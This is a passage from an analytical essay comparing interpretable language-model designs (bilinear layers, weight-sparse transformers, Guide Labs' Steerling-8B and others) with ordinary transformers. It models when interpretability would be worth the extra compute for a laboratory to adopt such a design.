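The bilinear layers in Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, change much less. The gated feed-forward layers in most current models multiply two projections of the input after passing one of them through a curved function. A bilinear layer leaves out the curve, so its output in any chosen direction is a quadratic form that can be computed from the weights alone:

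$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

The vectors $e_i$ are the input patterns that matter for this output, and the numbers $\lambda_i$ give their strength and sign. For example, a layer that computes $x_1x_2$ is computing $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, so its output is positive when the two inputs have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. Pearce and colleagues found that a few patterns often account for most of an output, and they describe the layer's performance as competitive.

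The most thorough attempt to train an interpretable language model is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025). After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models they kept about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron connected to only a few others. The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the parts the model could do without and removed them. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary ("dense") models with the same loss.

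The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and make the model fail. The model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

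Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix units but only about 60 trillion elsewhere, and the matrix units process scattered non-zero weights inefficiently. A program that multiplied only the non-zero weights, one in 1,000, would do a thousandth of the arithmetic at about a sixteenth of the speed, so it would run at most about 60 times faster. Training would speed up less, because computing the gradients still requires multiplying two dense matrices. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones. They also haven't managed to scale weight-sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

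A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense models such as a 70-million-parameter Pythia.

The largest interpretable design is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a transformer that generates text by filling in masked tokens, in blocks of 64. Between its last layer and its output head, a concept layer splits the final vector into three parts, $h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$. The part $\hat k$ combines directions for known concepts, from a library of more than 33,000 that people can read. The part $\hat u$ combines directions for about three times as many concepts that the model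 found for itself and that have no names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The output head is linear, so the score of each possible next word $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

An engineer can therefore read off how much each concept added to a word's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), described the model as "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Before instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, and six open models of similar size averaged 57.8. After tuning, on a partly different set of tests, Steerling averaged 33.6 and five such models averaged 45.4. The gap widened from 11% to 26% of the other models' average. But those models had two to 16 times as much training compute, and all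 but one, unlike Steerling, generate text in the usual order, so these scores can't show how much the concept layer lowers performance.

Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, on the same data and over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the layer imposes "a small, fixed" penalty that doesn't grow with scale. The evidence that the penalty doesn't grow is better than the evidence about its size. In their fitted curves for models that generate text in the usual order, loss levels off at 1.19 with the concept layer and 1.86 without it, which would mean that large enough models do better with the layer. This is probably an effect of the smallest models, in which the concept layer held up to 89% of the parameters. Those models were unusually bad as a result, so improvement with size looked unusually fast, which is how Madsen and colleagues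 explain the steep slope of the curve.

Two papers from June 2026 make shorter-range but more optimistic claims. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) shrinks each expert in a mixture-of-experts model to a single neuron with no non-linear step, and reports better compute efficiency and interpretability for the same amount of arithmetic. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) reports interpretable language models that match opaque equivalents, and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design".

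| Design | Size | Baseline | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 170 million | transformer, 124 million, same text | equal perplexity with 37% more parameters; 5.6 points behind on grammar |
| Bilinear layers | small language models | ordinary activation functions | "competitive" |
| Weight-sparse transformer | up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | dense model of equal ability | 100 to 1,000 times more compute |
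| Steerling-8B | 8 billion | open models, other data, 2 to 16 times more compute | 6.2 points behind before tuning, 11.8 after |
| Single-neuron experts | research models | equal arithmetic | claimed to be ahead |

Surveys disagree too. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) says that interpretable designs typically underperform on large, complex tasks, while *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports signs that they can stay competitive at scale. The first view fits the evidence better for now, because no interpretable design with more than a billion parameters has matched a strong transformer in a comparison with equal data and compute.

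### What interpretability would have to be worth

In the adoption condition, the saving in compute has to cover the switching cost $F$ and the expected loss from hidden deficits, $pL$. An interpretable design may bring a benefit of another kind. If $V$ is what interpretability is worth to the laboratory, in money, switching pays when

$$B(1-cg)+V>F+pL$$

Suppose again that the compute budget $B$ is 1,000 million dollars, the switching cost is 50 million and the expected loss is 180 million. An interpretable rival costs the same per token ($c=1$) but needs 10% more compute for equal quality ($g=1.1$). The compute bill rises by 100 million, so $V$ must exceed $100+50+180=330$ million dollars, about a third of the budget. The table applies the same numbers to other compute gaps.

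| Extra compute for equal quality | Comparable to | $V$ must exceed (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| none | a perfect match | 230 |
| 4% | Steerling's concept layer, if it costs nothing in quality | 270 |
| 10% | the example above | 330 |
| 37% | Backpack, if compute rises with parameters | 600 |
| 100 times as much in total | weight-sparse transformers, at the low end | 99,230 |

No plausible $V$ would justify training a laboratory's main model with sparse weights. For a design like Steerling's, $V$ would mostly have to cover switching cost and risk. The concept layer holds about 4% of the parameters in an eight-billion-parameter model, and Madsen and colleagues expect less than 1% in frontier models, because the layer grows more slowly than the rest of the network. But $F$ may be higher than for a recurrent layer, because Guide Labs had to build a concept library and label more than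 a trillion tokens of training text with it.

Interpretability could also lower $p$. If engineers could see a weakness inside the model before release, and this cut $p$ from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected loss would fall from 180 million to 60 million, and $V$ would need to exceed only 210 million. But the explanations could be wrong. With $p$ still at 0.3, if they had only a 60% chance of describing what the model really does and were worthless otherwise, they would have to be worth 550 million when correct for the example to break even.

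### The case for pessimism

Linear attention saved a great deal of arithmetic on long texts, yet it took more than four years to get from a research paper into a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and even then only alongside attention layers. A design that needs more compute should have worse prospects than one that needs less. Gao and colleagues go further about their own models, which they think are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. The forum post *Interpretability Isn't Free* argued from the example of SoLU that people should expect to lose some performance in exchange for interpretability.

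The history of recurrence supports this argument less well than it first seems to. Poor recall of exact details held pure recurrent models back. An interpretable design that keeps full attention doesn't have that weakness, so there is no reason to expect a similar delay from that cause.

A better reason for pessimism is that small-scale improvements rarely hold up when retested, as Narang's and Zhao's teams found. The claims for bilinear layers, single-neuron experts and the Standard Interpretable Model need the same kind of test by someone other than their inventors.

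Progress on ordinary transformers also matters. If the transformer became 5% cheaper and the interpretable model didn't, the required $V$ in the example would rise from 330 to 380 million. Such progress is a serious problem for weight-sparse models, which can't use the fast matrix units that most improvements rely on. It is a small problem for Steerling, which adds a concept layer on top of a transformer and so benefits from most transformer improvements.

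### The case for optimism

Alibaba and Moonshot changed their largest models after hybrids beat full attention in their own ablations. So large laboratories are willing to replace a central part of the transformer when their own experiments favour the change. Madsen and colleagues argue that their scaling results make an interpretable model of frontier quality feasible. All four of their measures of interpretability improved with compute. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights was more capable and easier to interpret, though training it on more text usually made its circuits larger.

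The encouragement applies mainly to designs that lose no quality. When Alibaba's team tested changes to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it did not measure how easily people can follow the model's computation, so $V$ was in effect zero. With $V=0$ and equal cost per token, the numbers above require $g$ to be below 0.77, so an interpretable design would have to reach equal quality with more than 23% less compute to win.

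Designs that change only the feed-forward layers face a much lower bar. Like SwiGLU, they leave attention and the KV cache unchanged, so both $F$ and $p$ should be small. Suppose that a bilinear layer needs 2% more compute, costs 10 million dollars to introduce and carries an expected loss of 30 million. Then $V$ would have to exceed only 60 million. If Schug's result held in large models, a laboratory might adopt single-neuron experts for efficiency alone and gain interpretability as well.

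Results from small ablations may not hold at full scale, as MiniMax found with its hybrids. Guide Labs had the same problem with Steerling. In tests at about a billion parameters, a schedule that masked more of the text as training went on looked slightly better than uniform masking. Over the full run it damaged the model's knowledge, and Steerling finished its main training with 29.8% on MMLU. Another 10 billion tokens of training with uniform masking raised the score to 41.6%, while the same amount with heavy masking left it at 28.0%. The fault came from how the model learned to generate text, not from its concept layer, but a laboratory considering an interpretable design would still have to account for such faults.

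### One readable layer among opaque ones

Laboratories brought recurrence into large models by replacing only some of the attention layers, and one that replaced three-quarters of them got three-quarters of the possible saving in cache memory. A partial change might improve interpretability much less, because an explanation with gaps can miss the step that matters.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that people can read 45 of a network's 60 layers, and that a certain behaviour depends on five layers, placed at random. The chance that all five are readable is

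$$\frac{\binom{45}{5}}{\binom{60}{5}}\approx0.22$$

Three-quarters of the layers would then give a complete explanation for less than a quarter of such behaviours. Real behaviours don't use random layers, and an incomplete explanation can be useful, but the benefit clearly doesn't grow in proportion to the number of layers, whereas the memory benefit does.

A Backpack's sense vectors are readable, but the 124-million-parameter transformer that weights them is not. If the model puts a large weight on one sense of "science", people can see that it did so but not why. In SoLU models, making some neurons more readable may have pushed other concepts into places where they were harder to find.

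In Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, each concept's contribution to a word's score is exact by construction, and steering a concept changes the text. But the transformer underneath determines which concepts are active, and nothing in the design explains how. If the model activates a concept such as "medical advice", an engineer can see the effect on the next word, but needs a separate method to estimate which input tokens activated the concept. A critical forum post with the same title as Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, describes the model as basically a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its output head. It warns that training the model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. That is too strong as a claim about the last step, where the concepts do affect the output in a way that can be measured exactly.

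Even the last step is only partly readable. After instruction tuning, the two concept parts account for 89% of the size of the contributions to word scores, and the unexplained residual accounts for 11%. The 89% includes unnamed concepts, so people can directly understand a smaller share. When Guide Labs removed the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, all of the output passed through the concepts, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from about 36% to 31%, and the company kept the residual.

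The experiment also suggests how partial adoption could work. If all information had to pass through one readable layer, the earlier layers could compute in any way, but their results would have to be put in terms that people understand. One such bottleneck in the right place might then be worth more than 45 readable layers that information can bypass. A chain of thought plays something like this role in current models, though a model can also pass information forward in its internal vectors. So far, closing the bypass has reduced quality, and it is unknown whether the loss shrinks in larger models. Guide Labs cited this uncertainty as a reason to keep the residual.

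### Who gains, and who would pay

Recurrence and interpretability differ most in who benefits. When Moonshot cuts the memory its model needs, it keeps the savings on hardware. If a laboratory builds a model that people can follow, some of the benefit goes to users who can check an answer, to competitors who learn from the published method, and to everyone who would be harmed by a model that behaved badly. Suppose the interpretable model in the example is worth 1,000 million dollars to all these groups together, but the laboratory can collect only a fifth of that. Then $V$ is 200 million, less than the 330 million the laboratory needs, so it sensibly declines a change that would be worth making for society as a whole.

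Laboratories would benefit directly from a model they could correct without retraining. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how to find the concepts behind a harmful output and suppress them while the model runs. Retraining, the usual remedy, is slower and more expensive. Guide Labs claims that this kind of control can replace thousands of safety training examples. But the company sells the approach, and a laboratory would want to know how often suppression works on a large model before deciding what it is worth.

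$V$ also includes only the value of interpretability beyond what ordinary transformers already offer. Researchers can apply probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders to a finished transformer without reducing its quality. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that such reverse engineering has produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer and understand. Adebayo heads Guide Labs, so he has an interest in the answer. If he is right, $V$ could be large. If the tools for ordinary models keep improving, $V$ will shrink, much as more efficient attention reduced the benefit of recurrence.

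Buyers could pay the difference. A laboratory with revenue of $3 billion would need its customers to pay 11% more, on average, to collect another $330 million. Chatbot users seem unlikely to pay that, though a bank or hospital that has to justify its decisions might. But these institutions may be satisfied with a written explanation that sounds convincing, and they can't easily check whether it is true.

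Regulation would change the calculation more than customer demand would. If a rule allowed only inspectable models in some market, an interpretable model would no longer have to match the transformer there, and $V$ would include all the profit from that market. The rule would also impose the extra compute on every competitor, so no laboratory would lose customers by paying for it. The effect would depend on what counted as inspectable, because a regulator that accepted a report from tools applied after training would let laboratories keep using ordinary transformers.

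Such a rule would also need an agreed test, and none exists. Gao and colleagues count the connections in a circuit, while Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through concepts and ask a language model to rate the concepts' labels. These measures can't be compared, and Gao and colleagues admit that small circuits don't fully capture what people mean by understanding a model. Developers of recurrent models could compare them with transformers using perplexity and, eventually, phone-book lookups. Good tests also exist for how much performance an interpretable challenger gives up, but the tests for how much interpretability it gains are poor.

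Interpretable models may also be useful without replacing anything. A small interpretable model might help explain a large opaque one, whereas a recurrent layer saves memory only in the model that contains it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse four-layer model together with a dense four-layer model and added "bridges", small maps that translate the internal vectors of one into those of the other at each layer. They changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The method had a weaker effect when the task was to predict whether a line of code should end in a colon.

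The adoption condition hardly applies to a model used this way, because the laboratory's main product doesn't change. Suppose a small dense model needs a ten-thousandth of the billion-dollar compute budget, or 100,000 dollars. A sparse counterpart would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much, between 10 and 100 million dollars. That is expensive for a research tool, but $V$ would no longer have to cover a switching cost or the risk of a failed product. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger models. They also propose training sparse models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and linking them to a frontier model.

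It is uncertain how far this would work. The bracket-counting failure appeared in both sparse and dense models, and both kinds predict poorly on largely the same tokens, so they may well share some mechanisms. But these experiments all used small models and simple code. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Studying a small model also can't explain an ability the model lacks, and a laboratory is likely to worry most about abilities that appear only in its largest models.
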